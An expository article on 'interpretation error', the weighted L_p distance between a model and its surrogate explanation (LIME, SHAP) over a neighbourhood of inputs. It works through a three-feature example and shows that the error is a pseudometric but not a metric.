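# Interpretation error: measuring a model explanation by its L_p distance from the model over a neighbourhood, and why this is not a metric

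## What does it mean to say that an explanation of a model is in error?

Interpretation error measures how far an explanation of a machine-learning model departs from the model itself. It applies when the explanation is a second, much simpler model that behaves roughly like the first. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* as a kind of average of the gap between the two models' outputs over a chosen collection of inputs.

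The target model, written f, is the model to be explained. It takes an input, such as a film review, a photograph or a row of test results, and returns a number, such as the probability that the review is favourable. A large neural network computes that number in so many steps that a person learns very little from reading them. But a customer may want to know why a bank's model refused a loan, and a developer may suspect that a model gets the right answers for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found such a model, a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy but whose output depended heavily on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

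Explanations of this sort are post hoc, meaning that they are made after training and leave the model unchanged. The person explaining the model feeds it inputs, records the outputs, and builds something simpler from the results.

### Surrogates and readable classes

That simpler model is the surrogate, g. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes how many methods build one. They collect variants of the input whose prediction needs explaining, record what f returns for each, and fit an interpretable model to the resulting pairs.

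Using the recipe requires first defining "interpretable" by choosing a readable class, the set of functions that count as simple enough to serve as explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues name linear models, decision trees and lists of rules as candidates. They also limit the size of these models, because a linear model with hundreds of non-zero weights is too hard to understand as a whole, even if each weight is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues leave the class as a parameter. If it admits only single features, the readable functions are the linear ones. If it also admits products of two features, a surrogate can express how one feature changes the effect of another. How complex to let the functions become is a judgement about what readers can understand, not a mathematical question.

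Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A surrogate g is needed only when f lies outside the readable class, and then g cannot equal f. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "[e]xplanations must be wrong," since an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read. One can accept the premise without going that far, since the argument implies only that g differs from f somewhere, not where or by how much.

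Here, an explanation is in error when it disagrees with the model, whether or not the model is right about the world. If f rates a hostile review as favourable, an accurate surrogate does too.

### Removing features

Comparing f with g requires inputs on which to compare them. A large family of methods gets them by removing parts of the one input under explanation. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a language model scores for sentiment. Blank out "never" and the score turns from positive to negative. Each variant corresponds to a string with one entry per word, +1 for a word that stays and −1 for a word that goes:

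| Text that the model receives | String |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | (+1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1) |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | (+1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1) |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | (+1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1) |
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1) |

Six words give 2⁶ = 64 strings of +1 and −1. Once the sentence and the rule for blanking words are fixed, the model has at most 64 different outputs, and f becomes a function from these strings to numbers, however the model works internally. Zhang and colleagues stress that this loses nothing for the methods in question, because those methods only query the model on these variants of the sentence.

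The blank is a baseline, a neutral value that stands in for whatever the method removed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, counted 26 methods that work by removal, and these use different baselines. Some put in zeros, some grey out or blur a patch of a photograph, and some average the model's output over many values that the missing feature might have taken. The choice of baseline is part of the definition of f on strings, so greying patches and blurring them give two different functions, even for the same network and photograph.

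Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can also leave unnatural fragments such as "movie bad". *LIME-LLM* (2026) treats this as a serious failing because a model trained on natural text may behave unreliably on fragments. A surrogate fitted to them also reproduces the unreliable behaviour.

### What LIME and SHAP return

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, is one of two removal methods that recur throughout the literature. It generates random variants of the input, weights each by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear function to the model's outputs by least squares. The user sees a short list of words or image patches, each with a weight. LIME is still in use. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) describes running it on a patient note with 500 randomly masked versions. The note's opening sentence alone has sixteen words, and so 65,536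 possible maskings, which means LIME fits its linear function to a small sample of the possible versions.

SHAP, due to Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. For a feature i, take a set S of other features, add i to it, and note how much the output v changes. Doing this for every possible S and averaging gives the weight of i:

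φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum is over every set S that does not contain i. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the features could be added. SHAP returns these weights and a base value, which is the model's output with all features absent. The base value and the weights add up exactly to the model's output on the full input. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses SHAP to score the words of a prompt by their effect on the probability a classifier assigns to the prompt being unsafe.

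Both lists of weights define surrogate models. Let zᵢ = 1 if feature i is present and zᵢ = 0 if it is absent. The weights then give the function g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, which predicts the output for every variant by subtracting the weights of the missing features from the total. SHAP guarantees a match at only one input, but testing it on neighbouring inputs is consistent with the aim Lundberg and Lee give for local explanation methods, which is to make g approximate f on variants close to the original. Zhang and colleagues do concede that the higher-order relatives of SHAP were not designed for neighbouring inputs, and that extending them there is their own step.

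The surrogate passes when f is linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite earlier proofs that LIME and SHAP recover the model's own coefficients in this case, but note that such guarantees do not extend to the complex models people most want explained. In the film sentence, for example, "never" and "fails" together make a favourable phrase, but a sum of separate word weights has no term for the pair. Kang and colleagues report that methods of this type give each of the two words a positive weight.

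### Why one matching input is not enough

To illustrate the problem, Zhang and colleagues describe a doctor who uses an AI system to help treat a diabetic patient. The patient has three positive test signals, A, B and C. The system recommends 4 units of insulin, and its explanation assigns weights of 1, 1 and 2 to A, B and C. The weights add to 4, so the explanation is exactly right at this input.

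The doctor then asks what the dose would be if C were absent. The explanation implies 2 units, the combined weight of A and B. But the system is non-linear, so it might output 3, with a new explanation that gives A and B weights of 1.5 each. Each explanation adds up to the system's output for the input that produced it, but the first misled the doctor about the next case. The doctor could not have predicted this from the original sum, 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

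The dose example is invented, but the same authors show the effect with SHAP on a real film review. SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 15.0%, but deleting the word lowered the network's output by only 6.6%.

To test an explanation fairly, we have to ask several what-if questions and decide which ones count and how heavily. A measure, written μ, records that decision. On a finite set of inputs, it is a list of weights that add up to 1. Suppose that in one clinic three patients in four have signals A, B and C, and the rest have only A and B. With the signals listed in that order, μ gives (+1, +1, +1) weight 3/4, (+1, +1, −1) weight 1/4, and the other six combinations weight 0. The two inputs with positive weight make up the support of μ.

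To average a quantity under μ, multiply its value at each input by the weight of that input and add the results. The average dose in this clinic is 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 3 = 3.75 units. Inputs outside the support contribute nothing. The system could recommend a dangerous dose for a patient with signal C alone, and no average under this μ would register it. (Where inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum, and the idea stays the same.)

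For an explanation of one prediction, μ usually concentrates on variants close to the input, and is then called a neighbourhood distribution. The person explaining the model has to choose how close. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that the choice of variants controls what a surrogate's explanation means, and they show that LIME and a version of SHAP give conflicting accounts of the same prediction on a standard dataset. A practitioner with both accounts needs some way to compare them.

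### A running example

Three features are enough to make such comparisons by hand. Zhang and colleagues work through this function:

f(x) = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4 − x₁x₂/5 + x₁x₃/6 − x₂x₃/7

Each xᵢ is +1 if feature i is present and −1 if it is removed, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where all the features are present. The three products in f make the effect of each feature depend on the other two. If the readable class included products of pairs, f would be its own explanation. Here the class includes only linear functions, with or without a constant term, so every surrogate must differ from f on at least one input, and three candidates differ from it on different inputs.

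The linear-part surrogate simply drops the products:

g(x) = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4

Zhang and colleagues list it as LIME's output. A least-squares fit returns it when all eight strings have equal weight. LIME usually gives more weight to variants near the original, which would change the coefficients.

The Shapley surrogate is their SHAP answer:

g(x) = 0.4833x₁ − 0.5048x₂ + 0.2619x₃

The coefficients of the Shapley surrogate follow from the Shapley formula if an absent feature takes the value 0. Adding x₁ to the empty set changes f by 0.5, adding it to x₂ alone by 0.3, to x₃ alone by 0.6667, and to both by 0.4667. The formula weights these changes by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.4833. Everywhere else in the example, an absent feature takes the value −1. Using −1 in the Shapley formula too would produce a different surrogate, the linear part lowered by 0.1762. "Shapley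 surrogate" here means the published version, with coefficients 0.4833, −0.5048 and 0.2619.

The one-flip surrogate matches f at (1, 1, 1) and at the three strings that differ from it in one place:

g(x) = 0.1762 + 0.4667x₁ − 0.6762x₂ + 0.2738x₃

Removing feature 1 alone takes f from 0.240 to −0.693, a fall of 0.933. Since this moves x₁ by 2, from +1 to −1, its coefficient is half the fall, 0.467. The other two coefficients are calculated in the same way, and the constant is chosen so that the surrogate equals f at (1, 1, 1). This surrogate does not come from Zhang and colleagues. Its coefficients and the further calculations on the example were worked out independently, and a reader can repeat them.

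| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | f | Linear-part | Shapley | One-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.240 | 0.417 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | −0.693 | −0.583 | −0.726 | −0.693 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1.593 | 1.083 | 1.250 | 1.593 |
| (1, 1, −1) | −0.307 | −0.083 | −0.283 | −0.307 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.474 | 0.583 | 0.726 | 1.045 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | −0.574 | −1.083 | −1.250 | −1.240 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | −0.140 | 0.083 | 0.283 | 0.660 |
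| (−1, −1, −1) | −0.593 | −0.417 | −0.240 | 0.112 |

The linear-part surrogate never matches f exactly, not even at the input it is supposed to explain. The Shapley surrogate matches it only at (1, 1, 1). The one-flip surrogate is exact in the first four rows, so a user who removed at most one feature would see no error, but it has the wrong sign in the last two rows.

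## How is interpretation error defined and calculated?

Zhang and colleagues define the interpretation error between a target model f and a surrogate g, with respect to a measure μ, as

Iₚ,μ(f, g) = ( ∫ |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ dμ(x) )^(1/p)

On a finite set of inputs the integral is a weighted sum, with one term μ(x) × |f(x) − g(x)|ᵖ for each input.

In the insulin example described earlier, the explanation matches the system's dose for three in four of the clinic's patients and is 1 unit too low for the rest, so the difference f − g is 0 with weight 3/4 and 1 with weight 1/4. With p = 1, the error is 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 units. With p = 2, the error is the square root of the average squared difference, √(3/4 × 0² + 1/4 × 1²) = √0.25 = 0.5 units.

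The absolute value in the formula stops an overestimate at one input from cancelling an underestimate at another. Without it, the linear-part surrogate of the running example would appear to have no error, because its signed differences from f average to exactly zero over the eight inputs, even though it differs from f at every one. The power p controls how much more large gaps count than small ones, and the measure μ determines which inputs matter. The root undoes the power, so the error is in the same units as the model's output, here units of insulin.

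Both p and μ are free choices, so an error value means little unless both are reported. Zhang and colleagues drop μ from the notation when it is uniform over all inputs. In their experiments, μ is uniform over a neighbourhood of the input being explained.

### The error of the three surrogates

For the running example, let μ give each of the eight strings a weight of 1/8. The upper part of the table lists the gap |f − g| at each string, and the lower part condenses each column into a single number in four ways.

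| | Linear-part | Shapley | One-flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 0.110 | 0.033 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.510 | 0.343 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.224 | 0.024 | 0 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.110 | 0.252 | 0.571 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | 0.510 | 0.676 | 0.667 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 0.224 | 0.424 | 0.800 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 0.176 | 0.352 | 0.705 |
| **Error, p = 1** | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.343 |
| **Error, p = 2** | 0.297 | 0.344 | 0.488 |
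| **Largest gap** | 0.510 | 0.676 | 0.800 |
| **Share of gaps ≥ 0.1** | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0.500 |

The linear-part surrogate has the lowest error for p = 1, p = 2 and the largest gap, even though it is the only one of the three surrogates that is wrong at the original input. The surrogates rank in the opposite order in the last row.

### What the choice of p rewards

With p = 1, only the total amount of disagreement matters, so one gap of 0.8 counts as much as eight gaps of 0.1. With p = 2, doubling a gap quadruples its contribution. The linear-part surrogate has two gaps of 0.510, which make up half of its total at p = 1 but 74% at p = 2. As p grows further, the largest gap increasingly determines the error. *Linear-Size QAC0 Channels* (2025), a paper on quantum circuits that uses the same kind of average, defines the case p = ∞ as the limit, which equals the largest absolute value. The linear-part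 error is 0.444 at p = 10 and 0.503 at p = 100, and its limit is 0.510.

The error never falls as p rises. To see why, take two powers p < q. The function that raises a non-negative number to the power q/p is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so applying it to an average gives at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Hence

( average of |f − g|ᵖ )^(q/p) ≤ average of |f − g|^q

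and taking q-th roots of both sides gives Iₚ ≤ I_q. The two are equal only if the gap has the same size at every input in the support. The argument needs weights that add up to 1. If we add up the eight terms without dividing by eight, the linear-part figures run the other way: 2.04 for p = 1, 0.84 for p = 2 and 0.51 for the largest gap. An error at p = 2 that exceeds another at p = 1 is therefore no evidence of a worse surrogate.

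In the table, p = 1, p = 2 and the largest gap agree on the order of the three surrogates, but this is luck. Shifting the linear-part surrogate up or down by a constant is enough to make them disagree:

| Surrogate | p = 1 | p = 2 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear part lowered by 0.176 | **0.200** | 0.345 | 0.686 |
| Linear part | 0.255 | **0.297** | 0.510 |
| Linear part raised by 0.143 | 0.326 | 0.330 | **0.367** |

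Each of these has, in one column, the lowest error possible for a linear function with a constant term. The lowered version is nearly right on six of the eight inputs and badly wrong on the other two, but its error is still low at p = 1. The raised version is wrong on every input, but never by more than 0.367. Which is the better explanation depends on whether its user minds frequent small mistakes or rare large ones more.

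### Counting the misses

The last row of the earlier table comes from a further quantity in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which they call L⁰:

L⁰ = ∫ 1[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ 0.1 ] dμ(x)

The bracket equals 1 when the gap is at least 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so L⁰ is the share of inputs, weighted by μ, on which the surrogate is off by 0.1 or more. The one-flip surrogate has the lowest L⁰ because it is exact on four inputs, and its gaps of up to 0.8 on the rest count the same as gaps of 0.1.

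A version without the threshold would count every input where f and g differ at all. Zhang and colleagues use it in their theory but judge it too strict for evaluating differences, since a gap of one part in a million counts as much as a large one. The threshold solves that problem but adds another arbitrary number. Two of the linear part's gaps are 0.1095, barely above the threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.2 would lower the linear part's L⁰ from 1 to 0.5, equal to the one-flip surrogate's and below the Shapley surrogate's, which would stay at 0.625. A suitable threshold also depends on the scale of the model's output. A tolerance of 0.1 is reasonable for a model that returns a probability, but would be odd for one that predicts house prices in dollars.

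The ordinary error limits how often large gaps can occur. The share of inputs with a gap of at least t is at most (Iₚ/t)ᵖ, because each of those inputs contributes at least tᵖ to the average. An error of 0.297 at p = 2 therefore means that gaps of 0.5 or more occur on at most 35% of inputs. The true figure for the linear-part surrogate is 25%. For t = 0.1, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

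### Why p = 2 is convenient

Most explanation methods of this kind already minimise a squared error. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that LIME, the regression form of SHAP, and Occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) all fit a linear function by minimising its expected squared difference from the model. They differ in how they weight the variants of the input.

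There is also a mathematical reason. For each set S of the n features, χ_S(x) is the product of the entries of the string x that belong to S. Three features give eight such products, which form the Fourier basis: 1 (from the empty set), x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃. For any n, every function f on strings of +1 and −1 can be written as a weighted sum of these products in exactly one way. The weight on χ_S, called the Fourier coefficient f̂_S, is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all strings. The f of the running example is already in this form, with coefficients 1/2, −1/3, 1/4, −1/5, 1/6 and −1/7, and zeros for the constant and for x₁x₂x₃.

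The basis has two useful properties under the uniform measure. The square of any χ_S is always 1. And two different products, multiplied together, average to zero. For instance, x₁x₂ times x₁x₃ is x₂x₃, because x₁² = 1, and x₂x₃ is +1 on half of the strings and −1 on the other half. Now write f − g as a sum of Fourier terms, square it, and average. All the cross terms vanish, which leaves

I₂(f, g)² = Σ_S ( f̂_S − ĝ_S )²

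This is Parseval's identity, applied to f − g. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives it from a more general result about the average of the product of two functions. Zhang and colleagues call p = 2 the natural choice because of this identity, which makes the distance between two functions' outputs equal to the distance between their coefficients.

The linear-part surrogate has the same coefficients as f except for the three products it drops. Its squared error is therefore 1/25 + 1/36 + 1/49 = 0.0882, which gives an error of 0.297. This matches the table and doesn't require evaluating either function. The Shapley surrogate drops the same products and also changes the three linear coefficients, by 0.0167, 0.1714 and 0.0119. The squares of these changes add 0.0298, for a total of 0.1180 and an error of 0.344. The one-flip surrogate's coefficient changes add 0.1503, mostly from the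 coefficient of x₂. The identity also implies that no linear surrogate can have an error below 0.297 here, since the missing products contribute 0.0882 to the squared error whatever the other coefficients are.

No relation this simple holds for p = 1. The absolute differences between the coefficients of f and those of its linear part add up to 0.510, twice the error of 0.255.

Researchers use the identity to shorten explanations. Deleting a term from a Fourier expansion adds the square of its coefficient to the squared error, so the best k terms to keep are those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method for finding groups of interacting features in the inputs of language models, does this. On sentiment classification and image captioning, about 200 coefficients were often enough to match the accuracy of a much larger set. Kang and colleagues give another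 reason to prefer the Fourier basis, which is that small noise in f stays small in the coefficients. If f is instead expanded in terms that are nonzero only when every feature in a group is present, the terms are not orthogonal and the noise can grow.

All of this depends on the uniform measure over the full set of strings. On the four strings with at most one feature removed, the one-flip surrogate has zero error, even though seven of its eight Fourier coefficients differ from those of f. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that LIME's non-uniform sampling makes it hard to combine with the Fourier basis.

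### Mean squared error and R²

The p = 2 error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) familiar from regression, with the outputs of f in place of the true answers. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) use it under that name in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. They draw 50,000 synthetic points around the input and take the root mean squared difference between the two models' predicted probabilities at those points. This estimates I₂,μ, where μ is a bell-shaped distribution cut off at a fixed radius.

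The squared version of interpretation error predates the paper that named it. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define "neighborhood-fidelity" as the average of (g − f)² over a distribution around the input, which is I₂,μ². Despite the name, lower is better. If the distribution puts all its weight on the input, they call the result point-fidelity, and note an earlier warning that it can mislead because it does not test how the surrogate generalises. The Shapley and one-flip surrogates both have a perfect point-fidelity of zero. Plumb and colleagues also add an approximation of neighborhood-fidelity to the loss function when training f, so that the model becomes easier to approximate. The squared error is differentiable, so this works with ordinary gradient-based training.

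Some evaluations report several of these errors. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits explanations of medical-image models, reports a weighted mean absolute error and a weighted mean squared error. If the weights add up to 1, these are the p = 1 error and the square of the p = 2 error.

It also reports R², probably the most common relative of interpretation error, and the one that *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, a recent variant of LIME, takes as its fidelity score, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). R² compares the squared error with the variance of the model's own output:

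R² = 1 − I₂,μ(f, g)² / Var_μ(f)

A perfect surrogate scores 1. A surrogate that always returns the average output of f scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Kang and colleagues call this score faithfulness, credit it to Zhang and colleagues, and estimate it on 10,000 random maskings of each input. It differs from the squared error at p = 2 only in the division by the variance.

*A regularity lemma, and low-weight approximators, for low-degree polynomial threshold functions* (2009) gives the variance under the uniform measure as the sum of the squares of all the Fourier coefficients except the constant. In the running example this is 0.512, so R² is 0.828 for the linear-part surrogate, 0.769 for the Shapley surrogate and 0.534 for the one-flip surrogate. The square root of the variance, 0.715, is a useful baseline, since it is the p = 2 error of an explanation that always outputs 0.

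For a fixed f and μ, R² and the p = 2 error must rank surrogates identically, but across different inputs or models their rankings can differ. For example, if a classifier's probability has a standard deviation of only 0.01 when words are removed from a review, a surrogate with an error of 0.02 has an R² of 1 − 4 = −3, even though few users would notice the gap. Where the output varies a lot, a surrogate can have a high R² and still have a sizeable error. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports an R² between 0.81 and 0.95 for surrogates of a network that grades essays, and describes this as 5% to 19% of the variance left unreproduced. The p = 2 error is the square root of the mean squared gap, so those percentages correspond to an error of 22% to 44% of the standard deviation of the network's scores.

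This R² also differs from the squared correlation, which some software reports under the same name. Subtracting 0.176 from the linear-part surrogate lowers its R² from 0.828 to 0.767 but leaves its correlation with f unchanged.

### Infidelity

A measure called infidelity looks less closely related, because it has no surrogate in it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start from a list of feature weights Φ and ask whether it predicts how much the output changes when the input does. Let δ be a random perturbation, so that x becomes x − δ. The weights predict a change of δ·Φ (each weight times the change in its feature, added up), and the actual change is f(x) − f(x − δ). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two:

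INFD = average over δ of ( δ·Φ − [ f(x) − f(x − δ) ] )²

To bring out the surrogate, write x′ = x − δ for the perturbed input, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) do in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, and define the linear function

g(x′) = f(x) − Φ·(x − x′)

This g has the weights Φ as its coefficients, and it equals f at the explained input, where x′ = x. Rearranging gives δ·Φ = f(x) − g(x′), and substituting that into the bracket gives

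δ·Φ − [ f(x) − f(x′) ] = f(x) − g(x′) − f(x) + f(x′) = f(x′) − g(x′)

Infidelity is therefore I₂,μ(f, g)², where μ is the distribution of the perturbed inputs x − δ and g is the linear surrogate that has slopes Φ and equals f at x.

Forcing g to match f at x can change which explanation scores better. Take x = (1, 1, 1) and let all eight strings be equally likely as perturbed inputs. The Shapley surrogate already agrees with f at x, so its infidelity equals its squared error, 0.1180. The linear-part surrogate doesn't agree with f at x. Infidelity keeps only its weights and shifts the function down by 0.176 to make it fit there, which raises the squared error from 0.0882 to 0.1192. The linear part therefore has a clearly lower interpretation error than the Shapley surrogate but a slightly higher infidelity. Yeh and colleagues deliberately emphasize changes, contrasting their measure with one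 that requires an explanation to capture the function's values. For methods based on gradients, Han and colleagues use a loss that compares only the slopes of f and g, so it is zero even when g is too high by the same amount everywhere.

Choosing the perturbation in infidelity amounts to choosing μ, and Yeh and colleagues show that different choices make different existing methods optimal. The gradient of f is optimal for very small changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular weighting of feature subsets. If the only perturbation is from x to a fixed baseline, μ puts all its weight on the baseline, and infidelity is zero whenever the predicted changes add up to the total change in output. In the running example, f falls by 0.833 between (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). The linear-part weights predict exactly this fall, so their infidelity is zero for this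 perturbation, although the explanation with these weights is off by 0.686 at (1, −1, 1).

Other tests of faithfulness have no such translation. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can rank two explanations in the opposite order to either of two popular scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output after removing the features the explanation ranks highest, and sufficiency is the drop after removing all the others. When the explanation is a list of weights, both scores use only the order of the features. The linear-part, Shapley and one-flip surrogates all rank the features x₁, x₃, x₂ from most positive to most negative. Removing the top feature, x₁, lowers f by 0.933, so comprehensiveness gives all three surrogates the same score, although their p = 2 errors range from 0.297 to 0.488.

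## Is interpretation error a metric?

Zhang, He and Yuan (2022) defined interpretation error in *Consistent and Truthful Interpretation with Fourier Analysis*, the first version of their paper. In a remark just below the definition, they call the error "only a loss function" and say it is not "a metric in ℓp space". They kept the remark when they revised the paper, but in the revised abstract they propose interpretation error as "a metric".

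The abstract uses the word in its everyday sense, for any number that measures quality. In mathematics, a metric is a distance d that meets four conditions for all f, g and h:

- d(f, g) is never negative.
- d(f, g) = 0 if f and g are identical, and only then.
- d(f, g) = d(g, f), which makes the distance symmetric.
- d(f, g) ≤ d(f, h) + d(h, g), so a detour through h is never shorter than the direct route. This is the triangle inequality.

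People rely on these conditions when they reason about distances. If a village is 3 km from a station and the station is 5 km from a lake, the village cannot be 20 km from the lake. Someone who replaces a large network with a smaller copy and then explains the copy needs a similar limit on how far the explanation can be from the original network.

The remark is true if it means only that interpretation error differs from the ordinary ℓp distance, which sums the p-th powers of all the gaps without weights. For the running example with p = 2, the ordinary distance between f and its linear part is 0.84, while the interpretation error with equal weights is 0.297. The remark is only partly true if it means that the error breaks the conditions for a metric. For a fixed μ and a fixed p of at least 1, the error is non-negative and symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. It can break only the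 condition that functions at distance zero are identical, and only when μ gives some inputs no weight.

Zhang and colleagues go on to say that μ can "therefore" weight inputs unequally, but a true metric would also allow this.

### Symmetry and the triangle inequality

Interpretation error is non-negative because |f − g| is never negative. It is also symmetric: swapping the model and the explanation doesn't change the error, because |f − g| equals |g − f|.

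The triangle inequality is harder to prove. For p = 1, it holds because |f − g| ≤ |f − h| + |h − g| at each input, and averaging preserves the inequality. For larger p, it is known as Minkowski's inequality. Courses often derive it from Hölder's inequality, as in UW Madison's *Lp spaces* (2020). Trimble's *p-norms* gives a more direct proof that uses only the convexity of |x|ᵖ.

Let A be the error between f and h, and B the error between h and g. If A = 0, then f and h agree wherever μ has weight, so f and h are equally far from g and there is nothing to prove. The same goes for B = 0. Otherwise, rescale the two differences:

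u = (f − h)/A and v = (h − g)/B

The average of |u|ᵖ is now 1, and so is the average of |v|ᵖ. With t = A/(A + B), the difference between f and g becomes a weighted mean of u and v:

(f − g)/(A + B) = tu + (1 − t)v

The function |x|ᵖ is convex, so |tu + (1 − t)v|ᵖ ≤ t|u|ᵖ + (1 − t)|v|ᵖ at every input. The average of the right-hand side is t + (1 − t) = 1, so the average of |f − g|ᵖ is at most (A + B)ᵖ. Taking p-th roots gives Iₚ(f, g) ≤ A + B.

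In the running example, with p = 2 and equal weights, the linear-part surrogate is 0.297 from f and 0.173 from the Shapley surrogate. The Shapley surrogate can therefore be at most 0.470 from f, and its actual error is 0.344.

This proof uses the measure only to average the two sides, so it works for any weights. Zhang and colleagues themselves use the triangle inequality to prove a lower bound on the combined error and inconsistency of local explanations. In an appendix, they also call the same formula, under the uniform measure, a norm. Any norm defines a metric in which the distance between f and g is the norm of f − g.

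Another way to see that unequal weights do no harm is to move them inside the absolute value. On a finite set of inputs,

Iₚ,μ(f, g) = ( Σₓ | μ(x)^(1/p) f(x) − μ(x)^(1/p) g(x) |ᵖ )^(1/p)

This is the ordinary, unweighted distance between two lists of numbers, after multiplying each entry by a fixed factor. In the clinic example, three patients in four have signals A, B and C. The AI system recommends doses of 4 units for them and 3 for the other patients, and the explanation implies 4 and 2. With p = 2 the factors are √(3/4) = 0.866 and √(1/4) = 0.5, which turn the doses into (3.46, 1.5) and (3.46, 1.0). The distance between these points is 0.5, the error calculated earlier. Different points stay apart if every weight is positive, but if a weight is zero, points that differ only in that entry end up in the same place.

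### Different functions at distance zero

Neighbourhoods routinely have weights of zero. The radius of a neighbourhood is the largest number of features that may differ from the original input. At radius 1, the neighbourhood of an input a contains a itself and the n strings that differ from it in one place. Write a⁽ⁱ⁾ for a with entry i flipped. Then, for any function f at all, the linear function

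g(x) = f(a) + Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ), with wᵢ = aᵢ [ f(a) − f(a⁽ⁱ⁾) ] / 2,

agrees with f on the whole neighbourhood. At x = a every term of the sum is zero, which leaves f(a). At x = a⁽ⁱ⁾ only the i-th term survives. There xᵢ − aᵢ = −2aᵢ, so the term equals −[ f(a) − f(a⁽ⁱ⁾) ] (because aᵢ² = 1), and g(x) = f(a⁽ⁱ⁾).

The fit is always possible because a linear function with a constant term has n + 1 coefficients, and the neighbourhood has n + 1 strings. For the running example at (1, 1, 1), the formula gives the one-flip surrogate. Its error over the neighbourhood's four strings is 0 for every p and every choice of weights, but it differs from f by up to 0.8 on the other four. Without the constant term, the best linear function for p = 2 and equal weights still has an error of 0.088 on this neighbourhood.

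The proof assumes nothing about f. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 strings, and the neighbourhood contains only 21 of them. A model could return anything on the other 1,048,555 without affecting the error. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the one-flip surrogate predicts the effect of deleting both "never" and "fails" by adding the effects of deleting each alone. No variant within radius 1 is missing both words, so the error at radius 1 cannot show whether this prediction is right.

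A pseudometric is a distance that meets every condition for a metric except that two different things can be at distance zero. Interpretation error is a pseudometric for any fixed μ and p ≥ 1.

Mathematicians usually turn a pseudometric into a metric by treating things at distance zero as the same thing. Garrett (2018), in *Lp spaces, convexity, basic inequalities*, does this for functions that differ only on a set of measure zero. At radius 1 in the running example, f and the one-flip surrogate then reduce to the same four numbers, 0.240, −0.693, 1.593 and −0.307. The construction is valid, but it removes the distinction between f and the surrogate, which a user of the explanation may care about.

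If μ gives weight to every string, no such step is necessary, because an error of zero means f and g agree everywhere. When inputs vary continuously, f and g can differ even if the error is zero. For example, two decision trees that both split at 0.5, but send 0.5 itself to different branches, are at distance zero under any μ with a smooth density.

The error at radius 1 also becomes a true metric if we restrict it to linear functions, because two linear functions that agree at a and at its n neighbours have the same coefficients. This doesn't extend to comparing a surrogate with the model, which can still be a different function when the distance between them is zero.

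Even when μ covers every string, the error is a metric only on functions of strings. Two language models could give identical scores to all 64 maskings of the film sentence and different scores to every other sentence. Han and colleagues construct such a case from sine waves. Suppose the input to explain is x = 1 and removal sets it to 0. The functions sin(πx) and sin(2πx) are both zero at 0 and at 1, so they match with or without removal, but at x = 0.5 they equal 1 and 0 respectively.

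Han and colleagues also make an exception for unseen inputs in their definition of a valid loss. A loss is valid if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every perturbation that the neighbourhood distribution can produce. This is the zero-distance condition, limited to the support of μ. Validity does not require symmetry or a triangle inequality, because Han and colleagues want a loss that methods can minimise, and minimising only involves comparing candidates with one fixed f. They prove that their loss for comparing slopes is valid only up to a constant.

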